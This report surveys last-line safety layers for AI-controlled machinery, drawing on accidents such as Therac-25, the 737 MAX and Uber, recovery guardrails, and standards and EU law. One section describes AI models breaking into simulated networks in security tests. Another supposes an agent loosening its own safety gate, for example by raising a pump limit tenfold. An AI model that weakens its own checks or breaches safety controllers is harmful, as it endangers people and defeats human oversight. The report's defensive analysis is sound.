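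Desktop DNA synthesisers make short strands of DNA from a sequence that the user enters. Screening software can compare the sequence with lists of toxin genes and genes from dangerous viruses and bacteria. But a close match doesn't prove that the sequence is dangerous, because harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives. Even a correct match doesn't show what the user intends, because a researcher developing a vaccine may need part of the same virus that an attacker would want.

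Companies that make DNA to order have staff look into the customer when a sequence raises concern. The manufacturer of a desktop DNA synthesizer can vet the laboratory that buys it, but later requests come from whoever is using the machine. US government guidance from 2023 therefore recommended that manufacturers vet buyers, verify users and build sequence screening into the machines.

A 2024 White House framework tied federal research funding to buying from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed legally requiring screening in the EU.

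### Who ends up judging?

Each of these devices checks for something observable, such as a position on a map, a familiar shape or a listed sequence. None detects purpose, and they leave doubtful cases to credentials or people. DJI eventually gave the whole decision to the pilot. The printer laws leave the definition of a suspicious shape to expert groups, and DNA screening depends on the specialists who compile the lists and review the matches. RoboGuard needs a designer to supply its general rules, and *EmbodiSafety* treats asking a person for help as a choice a robot should have.

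A list works well when nearly everyone it blocks is doing something dangerous. Few people have a good reason to fly a drone over a runway unannounced, so a map of no-fly zones can prevent many accidents while requiring only some paperwork from those who do. A list works much less well for a virus gene that vaccine researchers order regularly. The reviewer can use the sequence to pick out which orders to examine, but the decision depends on facts about the laboratory.

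An AI agent makes those facts harder to establish. If it runs a DNA synthesiser through the laboratory's account, the login confirms the laboratory's identity but not that anyone there wanted this sequence. A reviewer who asks for a reason may get the agent's explanation, which will repeat any misunderstanding of what the researcher wanted. The reviewer would have to ask the researcher directly.

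## How have last-line safety layers failed?

Some safety layers have contributed to accidents by blocking an action that people needed, or by taking a harmful one, because their designers hadn't planned for the situation. In other cases, the layer was missing, someone had switched it off, or intruders could rewrite it. None of the best-known cases involved a language model, but a gate for an AI agent can fail for the same reasons.

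### Warsaw, 1993: brakes that waited for the left wheels

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain in Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, ground spoilers (wing panels that rise to destroy lift) and reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers can be deadly in flight. In 1991, a reverser opened on a climbing Lauda Air Boeing 767, killing all 223 people on board. To keep them from deploying in flight, the A320's computers locked both systems until the aircraft was on the ground.

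*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), from Poland's official inquiry by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation, describes how the computers detected whether the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers could open only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers could extend only under the same condition or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

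The designers had assumed that a landed aircraft has its weight on both legs. But the pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots faster than usual, as their manual allowed. They also landed with the right wing low to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The left leg didn't register the ground until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The alternative test for the spoilers also needed the left wheels on the runway, and the crew had no way to override the lock.

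The effect of the delay can be roughly calculated, since stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a. The Commission gives an average deceleration of about 2.1 m/s² and estimates that the aircraft needed another 310 m of runway. Braking equally hard from first touch would have saved about 430 m, enough to stop on the runway. Braking from the moment the crew set the reversers to full, four seconds after first touch, would have saved only about 210 m, and the aircraft would have ended up close to the embankment.

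The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation named the crew's decisions as the main cause. The crew had landed with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit, and could still have aborted the landing. But the commission also found that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

The storm made strong braking necessary and also caused the kind of landing that the computers didn't recognise. Tests on ordinary landings would have made the rule look more reliable than it was in an emergency.

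### The Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor

In Warsaw, the rule failed even though the sensors were accurate, but on the Boeing 737 MAX the sensor itself was wrong. An automatic function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) moved the tail surface to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. MCAS took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

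On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, as DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports. Five months later, a similar malfunction caused another 737 MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

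Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct any wrong movement by MCAS. AVweb's *Lion Air* lists that assumption among the failings in Indonesia's final report, along with poor documentation and a maintenance lapse that left the sensor's error undetected. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the finding that reliance on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable. The Lion Air pilots corrected the movement more than 20 times, but MCAS started again a few seconds after each correction.

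The pilots of flight 610 could have stopped MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface. The day before, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of flight 610 had to work out what was happening while several alarms sounded.

Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. Two readings aren't enough to tell which sensor is right, but that doesn't matter because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The redesign also limits MCAS to one push per event and keeps that push weak enough for pilots to counter by pulling back on the controls.

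### Cruise, 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over was itself a safety response. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and San Francisco's fire department had complained about stalled robotaxis blocking its vehicles. Cruise's software was meant to choose between stopping and pulling over based on the type of collision. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over.

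The response was safe only if the software had classified the collision correctly and nobody was under the car. One camera showed the woman's legs, but the software didn't identify them as a person. The car stopped for good only when it detected an abnormal difference between its wheel speeds. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them still after similar collisions.

After hitting a person, the car had poor information about where she was. Moving risked a far worse error than waiting, even though a blocked lane can delay an ambulance. The car could have stayed put until someone had checked underneath it.

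### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping was safer than continuing for the Cruise taxi, but it may not be for a walking robot. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly moving its feet and shifting its weight. Safe torque off, which cuts the power that turns a motor, would make its legs go limp. Locking the joints with brakes wouldn't help, because a robot frozen in mid-step topples over.

A fall can do damage. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 joules, almost five times the energy of the loaded warehouse cart at its top speed. A better response than cutting the power is for the robot to put both feet down and kneel. But kneeling requires motor power and a working balance program, so the safety response then depends on complicated software, which cutting the power does not. If the balance program has failed, the robot may have no safe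 state.

Whether it is safer for a drug pump to stop or keep running depends on the drug. Norepinephrine has a half-life of roughly two minutes, so only about 3 per cent of the drug in the blood is left ten minutes after the pump stops. The patient's blood pressure could collapse before a nurse arrives. If the same pump holds morphine, stopping is usually safer, because pain is less dangerous than stopped breathing. A manufacturer therefore can't build in one safe state for every drug. The pump has to select its response from the drug name that staff enter, so it would respond wrongly if they entered the wrong name.

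### Recovery instead of refusal

Safety checks on an AI agent's output usually block whatever looks unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves open the hardest question, which is what the machine should do next. Their example is an AI that causes a crash by refusing to steer while its car is heading for an obstacle at high speed.

They propose a guardrail that predicts the consequences of a command and replaces it if necessary. It starts from a failure margin, ℓ(s), which measures how far the state of the world, s, is from failure. A negative margin means that the failure has happened. The value of the current situation, z, is

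V(z) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(s) ].

The part in brackets is the closest the system ever comes to failure. The maximum is over everything the agent might do from now on, so V is the margin it can keep if it does its best to stay safe. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. Q(z, a) is the margin it can keep if it takes action a first. The guardrail allows a proposed action if its Q is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q.

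Suppose the norepinephrine patient's blood pressure is 62 mmHg, and failure means a pressure below 55 or above 100. The agent asks to triple the rate. With invented predictions for each choice, where the pump follows that choice for ten minutes and then does its best to recover, the margins might be:

| Action | Most dangerous pressure reached | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the rate, as requested | 112 | −12 |
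| Stop the pump | 47 | −8 |
| Keep the previous rate | 60 | 5 |
| Raise the rate slightly | 62, the present value | 7 |

A gate that can only block commands and switch off would replace one failure with another. Keeping the previous rate would be acceptable, and raising it slightly would be better.

The Simplex design and the barrier functions used on robots also replace unsafe commands, but engineers have to write down how the machine moves. Nobody can do that for every situation an AI agent might meet. Pandya and colleagues instead train a language model to act as the guardrail. It learns by trial and error in simulation, using text descriptions of the situation and the actual outcomes, such as collisions. The same guardrail can check different agents without access to their internal workings. In their tests on simulated driving, online shopping and advice to a driver, it detected danger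 more reliably than guardrails trained to classify text. Replacing the agent's unsafe actions also balanced safety and task performance better than refusing them.

However, a trained guardrail only approximates V and Q, so it doesn't give the guarantee that a proven backup controller can. Somebody also has to choose the failure margin. A guardrail that can take action also has a risk that a gate limited to refusals doesn't, because the action itself can cause harm. Cruise's pullover was a recovery action. MCAS was a recovery system, and a false sensor reading made it keep correcting a danger that didn't exist.

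Refusal is therefore still better when doing nothing is harmless, as with a laboratory arm that hasn't started to move. Where doing nothing is dangerous, designers can limit the recovery action, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS. For the pump, they could keep the rate within 10 per cent of the last one a nurse approved and add an alarm that calls the nurse.

### What happens when permission ends?

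A machine may also have to stop an action because the agent no longer has permission for it. For example, a signed order may expire, a supervisor may revoke the agent's access, or somebody may suspect that an intruder controls the agent. Gill-Lakhowal's (2026) main point in *Physical AI Safety* is that losing permission differs from a fault or a hazard, since the machine may be working perfectly and the action may be safe.

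Physical actions also take time, and stopping partway can be worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose the laboratory arm is adding acid to a cooled reaction when the agent loses its permission:

| Stage | If the arm freezes | A better exit |
|---|---|---|
| The arm is empty | Nothing happens | Stay still |
| It is carrying an open flask | It holds the acid over the bench until someone arrives | Put the flask in the nearest rack, then stop |
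| It is pouring | The flask stays tilted and keeps pouring | Tilt the flask back, keep the cooling on and call a person |

Some of these exits may already exist. PackML, a common scheme for programming packaging machines, has separate procedures for holding, stopping and aborting, and the batch-control standard ISA-88 does something similar for chemical plants. Valves also have a set position for when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether these exits cover the loss of permission, since engineers usually designed them for other events.

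The exit shouldn't depend on the agent, because the agent may be the reason somebody withdrew permission. The ordinary controller could store the exit program and be allowed to run only that program. The machine would also need to detect that permission has ended. In the trapped-ion laboratory, for example, a script approved under an old limit stayed approved until the operator cancelled it by hand.

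An expiry time solves part of this problem, because the machine can enforce it without receiving a message. But the machine also needs a safe action to take when the time runs out. If nobody renews the nurse's four-hour order for norepinephrine, stopping the pump at the deadline endangers the patient the signature was meant to protect. The pump could instead hold the last rate, sound an alarm and refuse any further increase.

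Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved plan. Finding a short dangerous stage this way would take many trials. If a transfer takes 90 seconds and is dangerous for 2 of them, each random trial has about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the dangerous stage. A hundred trials would still miss it about one time in ten, so testers should also withdraw permission deliberately during the stages that worry them. Logs should show how long the withdrawal took to reach the actuator and who had approved the exit.

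### Therac-25: the interlock that became a line of code

A well-designed exit is useless if the layer that should trigger it is missing. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target on a turntable, using about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. If this stronger beam came on with the target out of the way, it hit the patient directly. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. The manufacturer, AECL, left those out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable.

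In two accidents at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The program did not detect the correction because it was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. The screen showed the right treatment, but the machine was set up for a different one.

The Therac-20's software had a closely related fault, and its operators sometimes made the same quick correction. When they did, a fuse blew or a circuit breaker tripped, and there was no overdose. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of a hardware interlock, because much the same programming error was harmless on the machine that had one.

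Another overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a fault in a safety check itself. The program used a counter to record whether the turntable still needed checking, and any value except zero meant that it did. The program added one to the counter on each pass, but the counter could hold only the values 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of those passes, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. AECL corrected the fault by storing the same nonzero number on every pass instead of counting up.

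Before the Therac-25 accidents, AECL calculated that the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy was 10⁻¹¹, but its analysis left out programming errors. Safety integrity levels don't express those errors as a failure rate either. The machine also stopped often, with error messages that explained very little, and operators got used to pressing a key to continue. In Tyler, an operator pressed the key after the first overdose, and the patient received a second one.

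AECL eventually added hardware that independently checked the turntable's position and could shut off the beam.

### Uber, 2018: emergency braking switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its own driving system was on.

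The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found technical reasons for this. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no rule for which system's commands took priority if both sent them. Even so, Uber had removed an independent safety layer without providing an equivalent one.

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid stopping for false alarms. The car covered about 18 metres in that second. After the delay, the system wasn't designed to brake hard if braking could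 no longer prevent the collision.

The last safeguard was the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause of the crash and criticised Uber for poor safety culture and weak supervision of its drivers.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with its own braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, compared with a real impact speed of about 63 km/h. Volvo was testing its own product, but the difference is large. Uber afterwards changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on during automated driving.

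The one-second delay also shows the risk of trying to prevent false refusals. Needless braking is annoying and can itself cause accidents, so engineers have good reason to suppress it. But Uber's delay suppressed necessary braking too, while the backup that might have made this tolerable was off.

### Triton, 2017: intruders in the safety controllers

In 2017, intruders installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were meant to shut the plant down if pressure, temperature or gas levels became dangerous. The United States later linked the attack to a Russian government research institute.

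The plant's safety controllers should have been unreachable from its ordinary networks, but the separation had failed. Each controller also had a physical key switch to prevent changes to its program during normal operation, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed changes. Either safeguard could have protected the plant if it had worked.

Nobody was hurt. The controllers' duplicate processors detected that their programs no longer matched and shut the plant down, much as a safety PLC cuts power when its two channels differ. That was lucky, because the programs would have matched if the intruders had correctly installed the same bad program in every processor. Staff had also missed the real cause of an earlier shutdown that summer, which they blamed on an equipment fault, and this gave the intruders more time in the plant.

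Therac-25 and Triton show two ways programmable safety can fail. In AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, software was the only barrier, and it contained mistakes from the start. In the Triton attack on a Saudi plant, the intruders could replace the programs on the safety controllers, even though those controllers were separate and certified.

### Is a separate network enough?

Many plants rely on firewalls and separate networks to keep outsiders away from their safety controllers. Recent results make these barriers less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

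Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute took five months to build the network, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would have about a 7 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the true rate is probably higher than 80 per cent.

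The conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The network was a company's office network with no safety controllers. The institute's simulated industrial control system is a more relevant test. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through it in 3 of 10 tries, and no earlier model had got through it at all.

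This means a safety case shouldn't assume that nobody can get from one network to another, especially when the agent that the controllers are meant to restrain is already inside the plant's systems. But none of this proves that an AI could take over a real plant's safety controllers.

Physical separation is stronger. A one-way link lets the safety controller send out its readings but can't carry a new program in. A key switch can disconnect the circuit that allows program changes. The drawback of both is that engineers have to visit the machine to install updates, including the new signature algorithms that many devices will soon need. If technicians leave the key in the position that allows changes to avoid those visits, only the network's defenses protect the controller, as happened in Saudi Arabia.

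### Who can change the limits?

Breaking in is only one way to weaken a gate. Several people can usually change it with full permission. For a hospital pump, they include:

| What they can change | Who normally changes it | How protection can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The drug library | Hospital pharmacists | A wrong or overly wide limit reaches every pump |
| The firmware | The manufacturer | An update removes or breaks a check |
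| The operating mode | Nurses | The pump runs without its drug library |
| Test and service settings | Technicians | The pump returns to the ward with a check still off |

Most of these routes have a good purpose. Pharmacists need to correct limits, manufacturers need to repair faults, and the pilots over the Java Sea needed a way to switch off MCAS. An override would have helped the crew in Warsaw, who had none. An override that works only in an emergency is hard to design, because the machine would have to detect the emergency, which it may already have failed to do.

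Designers can instead make an override conspicuous and temporary. It could work only from a switch on the machine, sound an alarm while it is active and end by itself after a few minutes. Uber's test car, by contrast, automatically disabled Volvo's braking every time it drove itself. Developers' own shortcuts need the same care. The trapped-ion gate, for instance, had a separate software route that skipped its review.

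Last-line safety layers are harder to get right if an AI writes the firmware or chooses the settings, because the same mistake can then enter both the limit and the command. For example, if a hospital allows at most 24 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute and the bag contains 16 micrograms per millilitre, the infusion pump's correct limit is 24 × 60/16 = 90 millilitres an hour. An agent that misreads the strength as 1.6 micrograms per millilitre would turn an intended dose of 8 micrograms a minute into 300 millilitres an hour, ten times too fast. A pump with the correct limit would reject that order. If the agent had also calculated the limit from the misread strength, the limit would be 900 millilitres an hour and the pump would accept the order.

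But if the same agent had also prepared the drug library, it would have calculated a limit of 24 × 60/1.6 = 900 millilitres an hour. The pump would then have accepted the order and delivered 80 micrograms a minute. Using a second copy of the agent to write the library wouldn't help much if both copies misread the same label. A pharmacist who checked the bag, or a scanner that read the strength from its barcode, would be a more independent safeguard.

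An agent may also weaken a check because it is trying to do its job. If its task is to reduce needless stops, adding a delay before braking would work, and Uber's engineers chose the same solution. The agent might also write a test for the new code, and the test would pass. A person reviewing hundreds of changes could easily approve one that raised a limit from 90 to 900.

For these reasons, an agent that sends commands shouldn't be able to change the gate that checks them. If an AI helps write the gate's code, people can keep the specification and the final tests where the AI can't edit them. As with ActPlane's preloaded rules, the AI could be allowed to tighten most limits but not loosen them. Loosening a limit would need approval from someone at the machine.

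The final test should use the real device. A technician could command the pump to deliver 300 millilitres an hour, with its tube emptying into a measuring cylinder, and see whether any liquid comes out. This would reveal a wrong limit even if the code, its tests and its documentation were all consistent.

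## What do standards and regulators ask for when an AI gives the commands?

European Union law will soon partly require that an AI be unable to loosen its own limits. Most other advice on AI and machinery is voluntary or still in draft, and more of it concerns AI that performs a safety function, such as detecting people, than AI that gives the commands.

### How close does the AI get to the safety function?

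ISO and IEC, which publish international engineering standards, addressed the subject in January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, separates three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function. In NVIDIA's forklift system, for example, an AI's count of people helps to determine whether the safety system is on.
- A conventional safety function around equipment that an AI controls, like the door switch and safety PLC that stop the laboratory arm.
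- AI as a tool for developing a safety function, such as an agent that writes a pump's drug limits.

A gate that checks an AI agent's commands is normally a conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements that a machine could fail. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. It grades each use of AI by how much the AI can affect the safety function:

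| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system |
| B | Helps to develop the safety system but doesn't run in it |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Sits outside the safety function, with enough separation that it can't affect it |

TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, and Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. At level D the class makes no difference, because existing standards are enough. At level C, there is no recognised way to show that the risk from a Class III agent is low enough.

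The agent that moves the laboratory arm could fall under level C or level D. It can't access the door switch or the safety PLC, which suggests level D. But TR 5469 lists an AI that changes how often the safety function has to act as an example of level C, and an agent that sends commands can easily do that. The cautious way to claim level D would be to design the safety function for constant demand, so that it is adequate however often the agent misbehaves.

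For AI-controlled equipment, TR 5469 describes a conventional backup, as in Simplex, and a supervisor that keeps commands within a safe range, as a barrier function does. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it behaves like the limiter and loses the benefit of using AI. A warehouse cart limited to 0.53 m/s at all times would have this problem.

Some decisions have neither a known safe range nor a safe backup. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, suggest that several AI models could vote in that case. The models would need different training data, development teams and sensors, or they might all make the same mistake.

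TR 5469 acknowledges that a technical supervisor isn't always feasible for highly complex decisions, and that a human supervisor can add risk. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too cautious.

### From advice to requirements

The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, but progress has been slow. ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project in May 2024, and the work continued in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to the ISO/IEC project record, the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published since.

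*Artificial intelligence*, from Germany's standards body DIN, summarizes the requirements part and covers the same three uses of AI. Engineers are to apply that part together with existing functional safety standards, so a conventional gate would still have to meet IEC 61508 or its equivalent for that type of machine. BSI, the British standards body, says the drafting group includes members from both the AI and functional safety committees.

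*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) gives some idea of what the group wants. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and is helping to write the rules, lists requirements management, configuration control and solid proof that the concept works. For the laboratory arm, this would probably mean a written specification of what the safety function must do, a record of every software version, and test results. Kindermann thinks engineers who used AI for safety today would have to justify the risk, though one day they might have to justify not using it.

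### What the security agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is more direct about language models. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment in places such as power stations, waterworks and factories. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information.

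The guidance places language models far from the machinery. It uses a common scheme that numbers the layers of an industrial network from level 0, the sensors and actuators, to levels 4 and 5, the business offices. Conventional predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agents that ran the ion trap and the mirror-coating machine worked much closer to the actuators.

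Where AI does take part in control, the agencies recommend that operators:

- limit how far it can control equipment without a person involved
- add points where a person can intervene if the AI is changing the control logic
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds for making that switch
- log the AI's actions under an identity of its own

They also want staff to keep practising manual operation, since a manual fallback is useless if nobody remembers how to run the plant.

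This is sensible advice, but it leaves the hardest design choices to the operator because it doesn't define "safety decision". An agent that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks is doing ordinary control, yet too much chlorine can poison people and too little can leave germs alive. If only an emergency shutdown counts as a safety decision, a language model could still set the dose.

CISA and its partners also don't give values for the thresholds or specify how quickly the fallback must take over. An operator who responds in 10 seconds may be quick enough for a slowly filling tank, but the warehouse cart travels 15 metres in that time at full speed. The guidance doesn't specify whether the check should run in ordinary software or separate hardware, or how reliable it has to be. Its examples of assessing and monitoring an AI system both concern predictive maintenance, where the AI recommends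 repairs and doesn't move anything. All of the guidance is voluntary.

### Robots with a safe way to stop, and robots without one

The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, is far more specific. Its safety functions apply to the robot's motion, no matter which program commands it. They include the reduced speed, monitored standstill and separation distance described earlier. The 2025 edition states its reliability requirements more explicitly than earlier editions did, and sets lighter requirements for small, weak and slow robots. It also adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety.

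The standard also requires the company that installs a robot to assess the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. This assessment should cover the difference between a push with an empty gripper and a push with a knife. An AI agent that accepts new requests makes the assessment harder, because the company can't examine tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for legged and wheeled robots that balance actively and are used in industrial workplaces. According to ISO's proposal, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. ISO listed it as a committee draft in 2026, and its requirements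 may still change. DIN lists a parallel European version, begun in January 2026.

The draft has to cover all significant hazards during intended use and foreseeable misuse. Its scope is robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. That definition rules out the usual last resort. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

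| Kind of stop | Effect on a balancing robot |
|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | It falls |
| Stop under control, then cut the power | It is safe if it can first kneel or sit |
| Stop under control and keep the power on | It stays up only while its balance program works |

A controlled stop also takes longer. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, compared with 0.88 m for the robot arm that needed 0.55 seconds to stop. The robot may also need extra clearance in case it topples.

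Reliability calculations change too. For an ordinary robot arm, a drive that unexpectedly loses power has failed in the safe direction. Suppose a humanoid has 12 leg motors, each of which loses power once in a million hours, and that losing any one makes it fall. The robot will then fall at a rate of

12 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour,

or once in about 83,000 hours. That is just outside even the SIL 1 range. In a fleet of 1,000 such robots running continuously, one would fall every three and a half days. Most falls might hit nobody, but the designers could no longer leave these failures out of the dangerous total.

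### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for machinery. It applies from 20 January 2027, and Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* points out that recent changes to EU law on AI haven't moved that date.

Under the Regulation's Annex III, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This gives legal force to much of the argument for denying an agent access to its own gate. A machine may still tighten a limit if doing so isn't dangerous.

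A control system that changes its own behaviour, or that works with some autonomy, must also not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and those records must be available for a year.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two of these involve AI. One is a safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The other is a machine with such a system built in, if that system has not been sold separately.

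The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and Intertek (2025), a testing company, warns that the term may cover much more than engineers expect. A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold, while a broad one could include models that learned their behaviour in training and never change afterwards. Most camera systems that detect people would need an outside assessor only on the broad reading.

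On either reading, the two categories concern AI that performs a safety function. A robot with an AI planner and a conventional safety PLC doesn't seem to fall into either category just because its planner learns. As a result, manufacturers have a good reason to keep AI out of the safety function, but no outside assessor has to examine the planner on these grounds.

### How it fits with the AI Act

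The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was going to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, the EU moved machinery to a list of products whose AI requirements will come mainly from their own laws. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

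EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. But the additional AI requirements could arrive more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move concerning because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards. In the meantime, Annex III already restricts what the control system of an AI-controlled machine may do, but more detailed duties, such as checking training data, may come late.

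The amended Act also defines a safety component as either a part meant to prevent or reduce risks, or a part whose failure endangers people or property. An AI planner isn't meant to protect anyone, but it could meet the second definition if its mistakes can injure people. A reliable gate would weaken the case for calling the planner a safety component, because fewer of its mistakes would be dangerous. If the planner is a safety component, whether it counts as high-risk normally depends on whether the machine needs an outside assessor.

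The norepinephrine pump is a medical device, so it comes under different law. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in medical devices will still apply directly, starting in August 2028.

### Does anyone check what a command is for?

These rules don't cover mistakes like the laboratory robot throwing away the wrong rack of specimens. Its speed, force and distance from people would all have complied with ISO 10218. ISO 25785-1 will probably have a similar gap for walking robots. It also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as acids, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid doing the arm's acid-pouring job.

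TR 5469 counts damage to property as harm, so losing the specimens would qualify. But someone would have had to list "discards the wrong rack" as a hazardous event in advance. TR 5469 acknowledges this difficulty, warning that AI projects often start from vague goals and that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of what is safe enough.

The Machinery Regulation goes a little further by requiring a machine to stay within its defined task. A robot assigned to move racks would not be allowed to repair the freezer. But if its defined task is discarding racks, discarding the wrong one would not violate this requirement.

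The accuracy and oversight requirements due by 2028 come closest to testing purpose, if they apply to the robot's AI at all. A manufacturer might have to measure how often the robot picks the wrong rack. If it did so once in 500 attempts, the laboratory could accept that rate or add a barcode reader, but from the rate alone it still wouldn't know which attempt was wrong.

CISA and its partners recommend checking an AI system's performance against the organisation's objectives and involving operators in critical decisions. In the laboratory example, someone who read the label before the robot emptied the rack could have saved the specimens. No law requires the laboratory to follow this advice, and the guidance doesn't specify which decisions are critical enough to need a person.
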